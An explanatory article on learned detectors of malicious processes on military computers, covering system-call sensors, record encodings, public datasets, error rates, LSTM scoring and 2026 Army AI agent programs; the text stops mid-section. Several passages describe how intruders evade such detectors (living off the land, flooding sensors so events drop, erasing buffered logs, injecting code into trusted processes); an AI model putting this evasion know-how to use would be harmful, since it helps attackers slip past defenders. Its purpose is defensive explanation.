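# Learned detectors of malicious processes on military computers: how they work, what they miss and how they are evaded

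## Processes, detectors and the military setting

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of computers and networks for violations of their security rules. Network-based detection inspects traffic between machines. Host-based detection examines what programs do on a single computer (an endpoint, such as a laptop or a server). It can find attacks that never leave one machine, and it has become more important as encryption hides more network traffic. Since the 1990s researchers have trained software to do part of this work. Such software is called a learned detector because it learns its decision rule from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces have an interest in learned detectors but face some unusual difficulties in using them.

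### Processes and system calls

A program on a disk is a file. When someone starts it, the operating system (the software that manages the machine, such as Windows or Linux) creates a process, which is a running copy of the program with its own memory, permissions and share of processor time. The process usually gets its permissions from the account that started it, so a text editor opened by a clerk can change the clerk's files but not the system's list of passwords.

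An ordinary process cannot reach the disk, the network or other processes directly, because the processor runs it in a restricted mode. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, has full access to the hardware. To request a service from the kernel, a process makes a system call. It places a number that identifies the service, along with details such as a file name, where the kernel can read them, and then executes an instruction that passes control to the kernel. The kernel checks permissions, performs or refuses the service, and returns a result or an error code. Even saving a document takes separate calls to open the file, write to it and close it.

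System calls are a natural thing to record because nearly everything a process does outside its own memory crosses this boundary. An early recording tool, the Basic Security Module audit facility in the Solaris operating system, was first developed largely to meet the US Defense Department's requirements for classified processing, according to *Experiments on Adaptive Techniques for Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (Draelos, Collins and colleagues, 2001). The study, from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, tested a recurrent network and a reinforcement-learning method on such records.

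### What makes a process intrusive

Draelos and colleagues define an intrusion, or attack, as an event that violates a system's security policy in an attempt to expose or corrupt data, or to make the data or the system unavailable. An attack consists of one or more steps, which they call exploits. One of their examples is the buffer overflow, in which an attacker feeds a program more data than its allotted memory can hold. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can redirect the program. If the program runs with high privileges, the attacker may gain them. Their other example is a plain database command that erases everything, issued by someone who has obtained the necessary privilege.

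The database command may look identical, as a system call or a line in a log, to something an administrator does on purpose, and only the history behind it makes it an intrusion. An intrusive process can also be a standard program. Most of the exploits that the Sandia team ran worked through standard utilities, such as those that eject a disk, format a floppy or change a password. It can also be unclear when normal activity becomes an intrusion. A single "ping", a short message that one machine sends another to see whether it answers, is normal, and there is no agreed number of pings at which the activity becomes reconnaissance. A detector therefore has to judge a trace, the time-ordered record of what a process did, and can seldom rely on a single event.

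### Three ways to detect an intrusion

Signature matching compares activity with stored patterns from known attacks. A signature is often a sequence of bytes that the attack needs in order to work. The comparison is quick, and a well-chosen signature rarely matches harmless activity. But a slight change to the attack can break the match, and an attack that nobody has catalogued has no signature. A looser pattern catches more variants but raises more false alarms, because it also matches harmless data.

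A detector can also learn classes of attack. Draelos and colleagues at Sandia favoured this approach, which they called generalised signature-based detection. The designer describes a known attack as a list of numbers, called features, and varies some of them in sensible ways to produce similar examples. The detector then learns the region these examples occupy and flags anything inside it, including attacks that nobody has recorded before. This assumes that related attacks lie close together when described by their features. The Sandia team could not say whether attacks that share a technique or a result do lie close together, or are scattered more or less at random. If they are scattered, there is no class to learn, and the detector will miss new attacks much as signature matching does. The detector will also raise false alarms if the region includes normal activity.

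Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it may catch wholly new methods. It misses attacks that stay within the normal range. It also raises many false alarms, because software, hardware and people's habits keep changing and most changes are harmless. Monitoring processes rather than users reduces this problem somewhat. Draelos and colleagues cite Ghosh and colleagues' argument that a process's behaviour is easier to capture than a user's and does not depend on who the user is.

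The Sandia team expected signature matching to miss many attacks but raise few false alarms. They rated detection by attack class and anomaly detection as average on misses, and anomaly detection as the worst of all on false alarms. They called these judgments open to debate and suggested combining the approaches. Recurrent networks (neural networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a summary of the past forward) can learn either attack classes or normal activity. So can reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn which action to take from rewards and penalties. A detector built with either technique still has the difficulties of the approach it uses.

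### Counting the errors

Most learned detectors give each process a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Each decision has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume a detector has classified 10,020 processes, of which 20 were malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
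| Harmless | 100 false positives | 9,900 true negatives | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of malicious processes that the detector flags, here 16 / 20, or 80%. The four false negatives are missed attacks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless processes that it flags, here 100 / 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 / (16 + 100), or about 14%. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% can therefore be wrong in about six out of seven of its alarms, because harmless processes are so much more common than malicious ones.

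Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. If a higher threshold leaves 12 true positives and 20 false positives, the detection rate drops to 60%, the false positive rate falls to 0.2% and precision rises to 37.5%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. Draelos and colleagues thought that a best threshold generally exists, but that it is hard to find and may change over time.

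The detection rate uses only the top row of the table, so a detector that flagged every process on the machine would score 100%.

### What is different about military computers

Military networks face attacks from states, which can prepare for a long time. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, from November 2024, reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group whose activity became public in May 2023, had penetrated US critical infrastructure on an unprecedented scale, and that the government was still finding remnants more than a year later. Those were mostly civilian systems, but the same kind of adversary targets armed forces. The group is associated with "living off the land", or using tools already on the machine, which leaves little for a signature to match. A long stay can also undermine anomaly detection, because if the intruder is present while defenders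 record normal activity, the detector may learn the intrusion as normal.

Armed forces also keep classified networks apart from the internet. This shuts out many attackers, but it makes it harder to use detectors that depend on a vendor's cloud service for updates or retraining. These networks can be large. About 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries top-secret US intelligence, according to Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, in ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*. He worried that an AI system without clear limits could set off effects across all these organisations.

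Examples of attacks with reliable labels are scarce everywhere, and secrecy makes them scarcer in the military. At the time of the Sandia study, the best-known collection was the one MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had gathered for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Draelos and colleagues report that detectors run on that data flagged some attacks that the organisers had not planted. These were real attacks by outsiders, but a less careful analyst would have counted the detections as false alarms. The labels also marked whole sessions as clean or hostile, with no record of when the attack occurred. The team ended up making its own data on an isolated network, but eleven recordings of exploits, three of normal activity and one that mixed the two are very little from which to learn what attacks in general look like.

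Military networks also run a mix of old and new software. An Army exercise with technology executives in April 2026 treated mixed networks, legacy systems and uneven modernisation as one of its two main problems, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army release reposted by EIN Presswire. A detector that learned normal activity from office computers was not trained on the control software of a radio or a weapon, and may well flag it. The consequences can be serious if the flag triggers an automatic response. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs and protects much of the Pentagon's shared network. In Lawrence (2026), *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, he describes an agent that changes a configuration without its operators understanding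 the change, so that "you're severing communications while we've got troops in contact".

New software, including detectors, also has to pass accreditation, the official approval to run on a military network. Every application for the Army's new battlefield command platform goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters operation, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The Army evidently finds onboarding too slow. In October 2026 it announced Project Gatekeeper, which uses AI to vet vendors' code in an isolated environment, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper, an effort to make it easier*. Learned detectors fit this process poorly because they lose accuracy as network activity changes unless they are retrained, and retraining changes what the reviewers approved.

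### Military use in 2026

The Pentagon wants more automation in network defence partly because it lacks staff. Its cyber workforce of about 240,000 is 24,000 short, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*. Brian Hermann, who heads cyber acquisition at DISA, would like to automate 75 to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work. Hermann also thinks that adversaries' use of AI will force the department to let AI tools make some decisions immediately. But Hermann said at the TechNet Cyber conference in 2026 that the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, as MeriTalk reported. It would first need grounds for accrediting such decisions and for trusting that an adversary had not hijacked the system or poisoned it, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. Under Hermann's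 gradual approach, humans first approve the response rules that an AI proposes. As trust grows, some of the rules take effect without waiting for approval.

Some AI tools are already in use on live networks. *Speed as a Weapon*, an official Army story (Garrett, 2026), reports that Army Cyber Command has added a workflow engine, NimbusAI, and a conversational interface, GuardianGPT, to its main data platform for cyber defence so that analysts can query the data in ordinary language. These tools help people search and summarise, and Garrett does not present them as detectors that classify individual processes.

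Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people that Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026, builds software agents for human work roles such as host analyst and data engineer. By August the command was using 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" to search the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. The agents train in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before they work under supervision on the Army's part of the network. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that none had strayed, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. A human was still in the loop for all of their work then. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army Cyber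 Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took a support analyst six months, a claim about speed that doesn't show how many attacks the agents miss.

Automatic response is still mostly a plan. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that read network sensor data and act on threats, with measures ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, the Army's solicitation asks for confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust, a kill switch for pending actions, a complete audit trail and an undo function, which is sensible because some actions will be mistakes. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the work, a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, as Harper (2026)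 reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations, has a task force studying how to run commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, from May 2026.

NATO is further along with commercial models, though for somewhat different work. Its communications agency has access to OpenAI models for tasks such as reviewing software and investigating suspicious activity, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (November 2026).

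Panoptic Junction, an Army Cyber Command tool, is the closest thing to a learned detector with a published military result. It uses a system's accreditation records and threat intelligence to work out where that system is most at risk, then searches event logs for anomalies and malicious activity. *Forging the Future*, an official Army article (Roman, 2025), reports that the prototype detected 87% of malicious activity and that a 12-month pilot was under way. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the figure at roughly 90%, according to a second-hand report in The Vanguard USA, *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

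Neither figure comes with a false positive rate or a description of the attacks in the test. With the invented counts above, a detection rate of 87% means the detector catches about 17 of the 20 malicious processes. A false positive rate of 0.1% would also give analysts 10 false alarms to sort through, and a rate of 5% would give them 500. Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, the commander at the time, told DefenseScoop that any missed detections in the prototype phase were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could pass as benign. But a failed attack that the detector does not flag is still a false negative. Draelos and colleagues considered failed attempts as important to detect as successful ones, because detecting them gives defenders time to act before the attacker finds something that works.

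Most results from live military networks are not public, which is understandable because a list of missed attacks would help an attacker. The public evidence on how well learned detectors work comes mainly from government laboratories, civilian research and a US Navy prize challenge that tested commercial products.

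## What is recorded about a running process

Before a learned detector can classify a running process, the system must convert the process's activity into a list of numbers. The system's designers choose which sensor observes the process, which events to keep, how to encode them, and how long a stretch of activity, called the window, the detector classifies at once. Each of these choices discards information that training cannot recover.

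### Sensors

A sensor can run as an ordinary program or inside the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compares the options on Linux. An ordinary program can attach itself to a process and interrupt it at every system call, but the constant switching is slow. It can also compare snapshots of the disk, which adds little overhead but misses any change that is undone before the next snapshot. Sensors inside the kernel are faster and cover more. The long-standing one is the Linux audit system, whose logging program is auditd. Most recent tools instead use eBPF, a mechanism that loads small programs into the kernel after checking that they will finish and will not corrupt memory. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux has also switched from auditd to eBPF, and Microsoft cites lower overhead and fewer conflicts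 between applications' rules.

The sensor's position in the kernel also affects what it records. At the start of a system call, it can record the request but not whether it succeeds. To record the result, it has to attach again at the end of the call, which Houssel and colleagues found roughly doubles the work per event. In 282 of Linux's 407 system calls, the process passes at least one value as an address in its own memory, and it can change what is stored there after the sensor reads it but before the kernel uses it. The log may then show a harmless file name when the kernel opened another file.

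Sensors attached to the kernel's security checks largely avoid both problems, because those checks run after the kernel has copied the values. In the team's tests, recording a single type of event this way increased processor time by about 1% for network and process workloads and about 7% for a file workload. But the checks do not cover every flow of data, so some activity can go unrecorded.

Builders also differ on which events matter. One sensor in the study monitors 81 system calls and another only nine points in the kernel. None of the teams behind these tools had verified that their selection was enough to reconstruct what happened. Refused requests are particularly difficult to handle because they show what an attacker tried, but a history that records them as successful is wrong.

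### One trace, five kinds of record

The invented and much shortened trace below shows a word processor starting a helper program to check spelling. The call "clone" creates a new process, "execve" loads a program into it, and a pipe is a channel through which two processes exchange data.

| Time (s) | Process | System call | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Word processor | open | letter.odt |
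| 0.11 | Word processor | read | letter.odt |
| 0.12 | Word processor | clone | the helper's process |
| 0.13 | Helper | execve | spellcheck |
| 0.14 | Helper | open | words.dic |
| 0.15 | Helper | read | words.dic |
| 1.20 | Helper | write | pipe |
| 1.21 | Word processor | read | pipe |
| 1.30 | Word processor | write | letter.odt |
| 1.31 | Word processor | close | letter.odt |

The simplest record is a system-call sequence, which lists only the names of the calls, in order. For the word processor, this gives open, read, clone, read, write, close. The sequence leaves out which files were involved, whether each call succeeded, and the pause of about a second. A program that opened a list of passwords, started a command shell, read the shell's output and wrote it to a file could produce the same sequence. Many researchers accept this loss because a call's details vary in number and type,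 which makes them awkward to encode.

The names of the calls still have to be converted into numbers. The number that identifies a call is only a label (call 4 is not twice call 2), so the usual solution is one-hot encoding, which represents each call as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that call's position. If the six kinds of call in the table were the only ones, "open" would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "read" would be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). An embedding instead gives each call a short list of learned numbers, so that calls used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A cruder option replaces each call with the part of the kernel that handles it, so open, read, write and close all become "file systems".

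Wunderlich, Ring and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of System Call Representations for Intrusion Detection*, fed different encodings of system calls to small recurrent networks and tested them on windows of 20 calls from an Australian dataset. With one-hot encoding of 341 calls, the network flagged 95% of the windows from attack traces and 16% of the normal ones. With one kind of pretrained embedding the figures were 92% and 17%, and with another they were 79% and 14%. Grouping the 341 calls by which of seven parts of the kernel they belong to gave 80% and 24%, worse than one-hot encoding on both measures. A plausible reason is that this grouping records reading a file and overwriting one as the same event.

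Recording full sequences generates a lot of data. *Process Monitoring on Sequences of System Call Count Vectors* (Dymshits, Myara and Tolpin, 2017) reports that a single process can make tens of thousands of calls a second, and a moderately busy computer a million. Its method, developed at PayPal, counts the calls of each type in each second. If the counts are listed in the order open, read, write, close, clone, execve, the word processor's first second becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and its next second becomes (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Each process then sends about 300 numbers a second, however busy it is, and one server could monitor 20,000 computers.

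Counting loses the order of calls within each second, so a process that wrote to the letter before it read the pipe would produce the same numbers. Dymshits and colleagues also divided each count by the total for that second, which removes the volume of activity. A program that overwrites thousands of documents could then look much like one that saves a single letter. The counts do stay in order from one second to the next, which seems to help. On PayPal's production servers, a recurrent network that read ten seconds in sequence identified programs with a recall of 92%, against 80% for the best method that judged each second separately and took a vote. The test involved telling 20 ordinary programs apart and included no attacks, so it shows that counts help identify a program but provides little evidence about whether they reveal an intrusion.

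Recording processor, memory, disk and network use takes even fewer resources. A sensor might record that in one second the computer used 12% of its processor time and slightly more memory than before, and sent or received no network traffic. These readings show activity that system calls miss. For example, between 0.15 and 1.20 seconds the helper makes no system calls but uses the processor to compare words in its own memory. The readings don't show which files were involved, the order of actions or, if they cover the whole machine, which process was responsible.

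This last omission makes detection less accurate. Earlier researchers had run each sample alone on a virtual machine and detected malware from such readings. *Enhancing Enterprise Network Security* (Pratomo, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) found that background applications reduced the accuracy of that approach by about 20% on average. The team then recorded events for each process separately, including the files it created and the connections it made. This raised the detection rate by about five percentage points over the machine-level model. Resource use can also be recorded per process. *Automated Machine Learning for Deep Learning based Malware Detection* (2023) describes detectors that read a grid with one row for each process and one column for each measurement. The paper also warns that continuous monitoring can carry a high overhead.

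Hardware performance counters are units in the processor, below the operating system, that count events such as completed instructions, branches and misses in the cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor). Engineers normally use them to find bottlenecks in code. They would record the helper's second of computation in detail, but not its file name, its parent process or any other hint of its purpose. Detection therefore depends on malware of the same family doing similar things even when its code differs, an assumption that *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) calls essential.

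In *SoK*, a review whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", Das, Werner and colleagues describe several practical obstacles to using processor event counters. Processors support hundreds of countable events, but a modern Intel core has only seven counters, three of which always count the same things. The counters belong to the core, so a process's figures will include other programs' activity unless the sensor saves the values every time the kernel switches processes. Some counts also vary between identical runs. According to *HPCCFA* (2026), counts of completed instructions and branches taken should repeat exactly, but counts of cache hits and misses may not. Das and colleagues report that a variation of 1 to 5% can spoil a detector that relies on small differences. Only four of the 41 security papers they reviewed acknowledged the problem.

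Counters alone look like a weak basis for a detector, and researchers dispute whether they can detect malware at all. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) cites a 2018 experiment in which counters could not separate malicious from harmless programs. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, who had criticised shortcomings in this research, wrote in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021) that many researchers had since avoided them. In *SoK* (2024), Zhu, Yarom and colleagues considered the narrower problem of detecting attacks that spy on other programs through shared parts of the processor, and judged most of the promising results unlikely to hold in realistic use.

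A provenance graph keeps the relationships that the other records lose. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is a timestamped action of one on another. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses nine types of action. These cover seven of the ten events in the example: the word processor opens, reads and writes the letter and clones the helper, which executes the spelling program and opens and reads the dictionary. The graph omits the closing of a file, which is not among the nine types, and it also omits the helper's answer unless the sensor reports the pipe as a file. But it does show what an analyst would want to know, that the word processor started a spelling checker and not a command shell.

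KAIROS encodes a file name by splitting its path by folder. For /usr/share/words.dic, it takes "/usr", "/usr/share" and the full path, turns each into a list of 16 numbers with a fixed formula, and adds the three lists position by position, so files in the same folder get similar numbers. Each edge becomes 41 numbers, with 16 for each end and a 9-number one-hot code for the type of action. The encoding leaves out file contents and the amount of data moved. The graph also omits calculations inside a process, and Cheng and colleagues exclude hardware-level attacks because kernel logs do not usually capture them. Of the five kinds of record, the graph has the most context but is the hardest to collect.

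### Windows and the order of events

Most detectors assess windows shorter than a process's full run, because waiting for the process to finish would often let the attack finish too. Wunderlich and colleagues used windows of 20 calls, which last only two milliseconds in a process that makes 10,000 calls a second. PayPal's windows lasted ten seconds and those of KAIROS 15 minutes. Short windows allow quick detection but provide little context, and they make labels unreliable. If a process runs normally until an attack near its end, but every window is given the whole trace's "malicious" label, the detector will learn to treat some normal behaviour as malicious. Wunderlich and colleagues chose 20 calls, rather than the 5, 6 or 11 common in earlier work, partly to reduce this risk.

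Even a 15-minute window can be too short to catch an intruder who works slowly. In *SoK*, a review of how host-based detectors handle time, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) note that the detector CrossGuard uses 15-minute windows, but the attack steps in its own industrial test were 45 to 75 minutes apart. KAIROS addresses this problem by linking windows in which the same suspicious process, file or connection appears.

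Heinzl and Nissl's larger criticism is that timestamps may not show the order of events. A timestamp may mark when an event happened or when its record reached the collector, and the clocks of two computers may disagree. Suppose someone reads a password file on one machine and logs in to another. A detector can establish from timestamps alone that the file was read first only if the gap between the two timestamps is larger than the combined possible error of the clocks. Heinzl and Nissl found no stated numerical limit on that error for any of the systems they sampled. Detectors that read the calls of a single process mostly avoid the problem because they need only the order of events within that process.

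Records can also arrive late or not at all. Of 52 papers on detectors that take host records as input, only four describe any condition on the order of those records. KAIROS, for example, takes events in chronological order. None of the 52 specifies when its conclusions would still hold if records were delayed or missing. Some of the systems may handle delayed or missing records better than their papers suggest, but a buyer could not tell from the papers which ones do.

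### Busy machines

A real computer runs hundreds of processes, and the kernel switches between them constantly, so their events arrive interleaved. Sensors sort the events by process number, but operating systems reuse these numbers after a process ends. Heinzl and Nissl found no paper that explains how its system tells processes apart when a number is reused. Pratomo and colleagues' sensor gave different processes the same supposedly unique identifier until they installed Windows updates.

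It is harder to tell which process is responsible for malicious activity. If a malicious document takes over a word processor, every process the word processor starts afterwards is suspect, including the genuine spelling checker. Some graph-based systems pass suspicion along the edges of the graph, and KAIROS treats all the time windows in a flagged chain as abnormal. This helps catch an attacker who hands work to a new process, but harmless child processes also come under suspicion, which matters most when the response is to kill the process. The opposite error occurs when an attacker injects code into a legitimate process, because the code's actions appear under a trusted name.

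Sensors also compete with other programs for processor time. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich used a two-core machine to run a test that imitates a mail server's file activity. The graph-based sensors CamFlow and ProvBPF lost about 66% and 98% of the events, respectively. CamFlow dropped records whenever its logging program reached 100% processor use, and this kept happening until the researchers had slowed the test 16-fold. The audit system lost nothing, but it slowed the test about eightfold. Three minutes of activity produced between 9 and 41 gigabytes of logs, depending on the sensor.

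Houssel and colleagues got similar results in 2026, when the four graph-building tools they tested lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. One of these tools, SPADE, takes its events from the audit system, which had lost nothing in the earlier study. The results probably differ because Sekar and colleagues tuned every sensor for performance, whereas Houssel and colleagues kept the default settings. The sensor that Sekar's team built, eAudit, lost nothing in either study, but it produces a plain stream of events, so another program has to build the graph.

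These were stress tests, and an office laptop would probably lose far less. But Sekar and colleagues point out that an attacker can wait for a busy period or create one. They also found up to 435,000 records waiting in memory at a time, about a second's worth of activity, which an intruder with full control could erase before they reached the disk. Heinzl and Nissl cite a detector, EagleEye, for which even one or two missing events can change the classification.

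### The public datasets

Few researchers can record a live network under attack, so most train and test detectors on a handful of public datasets. The main datasets come from staged exercises or laboratory machines, and traces recorded in a sandbox can differ from those of a computer in daily use.

*A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) describes the datasets that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made with DARPA from 1998 as the first public standard ones. The 1998 and 1999 sets combine network traffic with system-call records. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (2016) reports that the 1998 host records came from a server running Solaris 2.5.1. A known flaw of the 1999 set is that its network traffic lacks the damaged and odd packets found on real networks. For a detector that reads system calls, this matters less than the coarse labels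 that the Sandia team complained about. The most serious problem is the data's age, because attacks from the 1990s on an obsolete operating system are very poor evidence about attacks in 2026.

The Australian Defence Force Academy's Linux dataset, ADFA-LD, appeared in 2013 as a replacement. *Deep Learning-based Hybrid Model for Efficient Anomaly Detection* (Osamor and Wellman, 2022) describes how its creators recorded a server running Ubuntu 11.04 with web, database, file-transfer and remote-login services. The dataset has about 5,200 normal traces and 746 attack traces, which cover password guessing, the creation of a user account and several ways of controlling the server remotely. *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) lists it as outdated and notes that it lacks the calls' arguments and return values. A detector trained on it therefore cannot learn to distinguish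 opening a dictionary from opening a password file. Because normal traces far outnumber attack traces, a detector that called everything harmless would have been 93% accurate on Wunderlich and colleagues' test split. The 96% accuracy that Osamor and Wellman report is therefore hard to interpret without a detection rate.

DARPA's Transparent Computing programme produced much richer data. In a two-week exercise in 2018, attackers broke into machines monitored by five provenance systems, including THEIA and CADETS. Another exercise followed in 2019. A later DARPA dataset, OpTC, is similar. Cheng and colleagues counted the edges in the graphs they built from this data.

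| Dataset | Edges (millions) | Attack edges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, THEIA | 32.4 | 3,119 | 0.010% |
| 2018, CADETS | 10.1 | 1,248 | 0.012% |
| 2019, THEIA | 55.4 | 86,111 | 0.156% |
| 2019, CADETS | 26.5 | 793 | 0.003% |
| OpTC | 75.0 | 33,504 | 0.045% |

Attacks are realistically rare in the data, but the machines are less realistic. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the THEIA hosts ran Ubuntu 12.04, which was already six years old in 2018. Scripts generated the harmless background activity, such as simulated logins. *Xanthus* (2020) notes that DARPA did not release the background data captured before the 2018 exercise, which makes it hard to test a detector that has to learn what is normal. Such a detector can still be trained on harmless activity recorded before the attacks began, as Cheng and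 colleagues did with KAIROS, but that activity is partly artificial. Researchers usually replay the files offline, so their tests do not show what happens when a sensor falls behind.

Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, measured how much such faults affect detectors' scores. They looked for background behaviour that repeated at predictable intervals, and for attack behaviour that stood out because it never occurred in the harmless training data. They then tested four detectors, including KAIROS, on the Transparent Computing data, OpTC and two other datasets. For all four, the artificial background greatly inflated the share of harmless activity correctly left alone, and conspicuous attacks inflated the share of attacks caught. Published scores on these datasets are therefore likely to be higher than the same detectors would achieve against a careful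 intruder on a busy network.

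## How a recurrent network scores a process

Once a sensor's records have been converted to lists of numbers, a recurrent network can read them one event at a time. After each event it updates another list of numbers, the hidden state, which is its only memory of the trace so far. The detector converts the hidden state into a score. Depending on the detector's training, the score estimates either how much the trace resembles known attacks or how far it departs from normal activity.

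### The recurrent update

Let xₜ be the numbers that encode event t, such as the one-hot row for "open". The simplest recurrent network computes

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state after event t, and hₜ₋₁ is the state before it. The state usually starts as all zeros. W and U are tables of learned weights that multiply the event and the previous state, and b is a list of learned constants. The tanh function maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The same W, U and b apply at every step, so the network can read a trace of any length. Since each state depends on the one before, a "read" that follows "open" leaves the network in a different state from a "read" that follows "clone".

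Training compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly according to how much it contributed to the error. To learn from an early event, training has to carry the error back through every later step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is always 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the error is left after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from the early event. If it is always 1.1, the error grows about 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. They matter for intrusion detection because, as Dymshits and colleagues point out, a system call can depend on the outcome of another call hundreds of calls earlier.

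### Gates

Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces the problem by adding a second list of numbers, the cell state cₜ, and three gates. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much information passes.

| Part | Equation | What it controls or holds |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | How much of the old cell state to keep |
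| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | How much new information to store |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | The new information itself |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | The long-term memory |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | How much of the memory to reveal |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | What the rest of the detector sees |

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists position by position. Each numbered W, U and b is a separate set of learned weights.

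The fourth row lets the network retain information over many events, because the old cell state passes to the next step through only a multiplication by fₜ and an addition, without going through tanh or a table of weights. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, about 37% of a stored value remains after 100 events. In principle, a network could set one position in the cell state when a process opens a password file and keep it set until the process connects to another machine. The network has to learn this rule in training, and it will do so only if the rule reduces its error on the training data and the encoding includes file names.

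The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, is a simpler design with no separate cell state:

zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

nₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ nₜ

The reset gate rₜ sets how much of the previous state goes into the candidate nₜ. The update gate zₜ then sets the mix of previous state and candidate in the new state. When zₜ is close to 0, the state hardly changes. A GRU has three sets of weights and an LSTM of the same size has four, but the GRU performs about as well, according to *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (Fournier, Aloise and Costa, 2023).

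Gates lengthen the memory but do not make it unlimited. Fournier and colleagues cite estimates that an LSTM reading ordinary text effectively uses only the last 200 to 400 words. If the same range holds for system calls, the network effectively uses only the last 20 to 40 milliseconds of activity from a process that makes 10,000 calls a second.

### Two kinds of score

A classifier learns from traces that someone has labelled as malicious or harmless. After the last of n events, it computes

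p = σ(v · hₙ + a)

where v is a list of learned weights, a is a learned constant, and v · hₙ multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Training pushes p towards 1 for malicious traces and towards 0 for harmless ones. Such a detector learns attack classes, so it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

A next-event predictor needs only normal traces. After each event, it computes a probability for every event that could come next:

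probabilities = softmax(V hₜ + d)

V and d are again learned weights and constants. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Training raises the probability of whatever actually came next in the normal traces. To score a new trace, the detector looks up the probability pₜ that the network gave to each event that occurred, and takes the average negative log probability:

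S = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

An event to which the network assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and an improbable one adds a lot. *Whetstones* (2026) credits DeepLog, a 2017 detector for system logs, with establishing the principle of treating improbable events as anomalies.

Like any anomaly detector, the network can also flag harmless changes. Fournier and colleagues argue that most published "anomaly detectors" are really novelty detectors, and that something else has to decide whether the novelty is harmful.

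### Averages, windows and maxima

Suppose a process produces four events, and the network had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.002. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92, 0.51 and 6.21, which add up to 8.33. The score is their average, 8.33 / 4, or about 2.08. With a threshold of 1.5, the detector flags the process.

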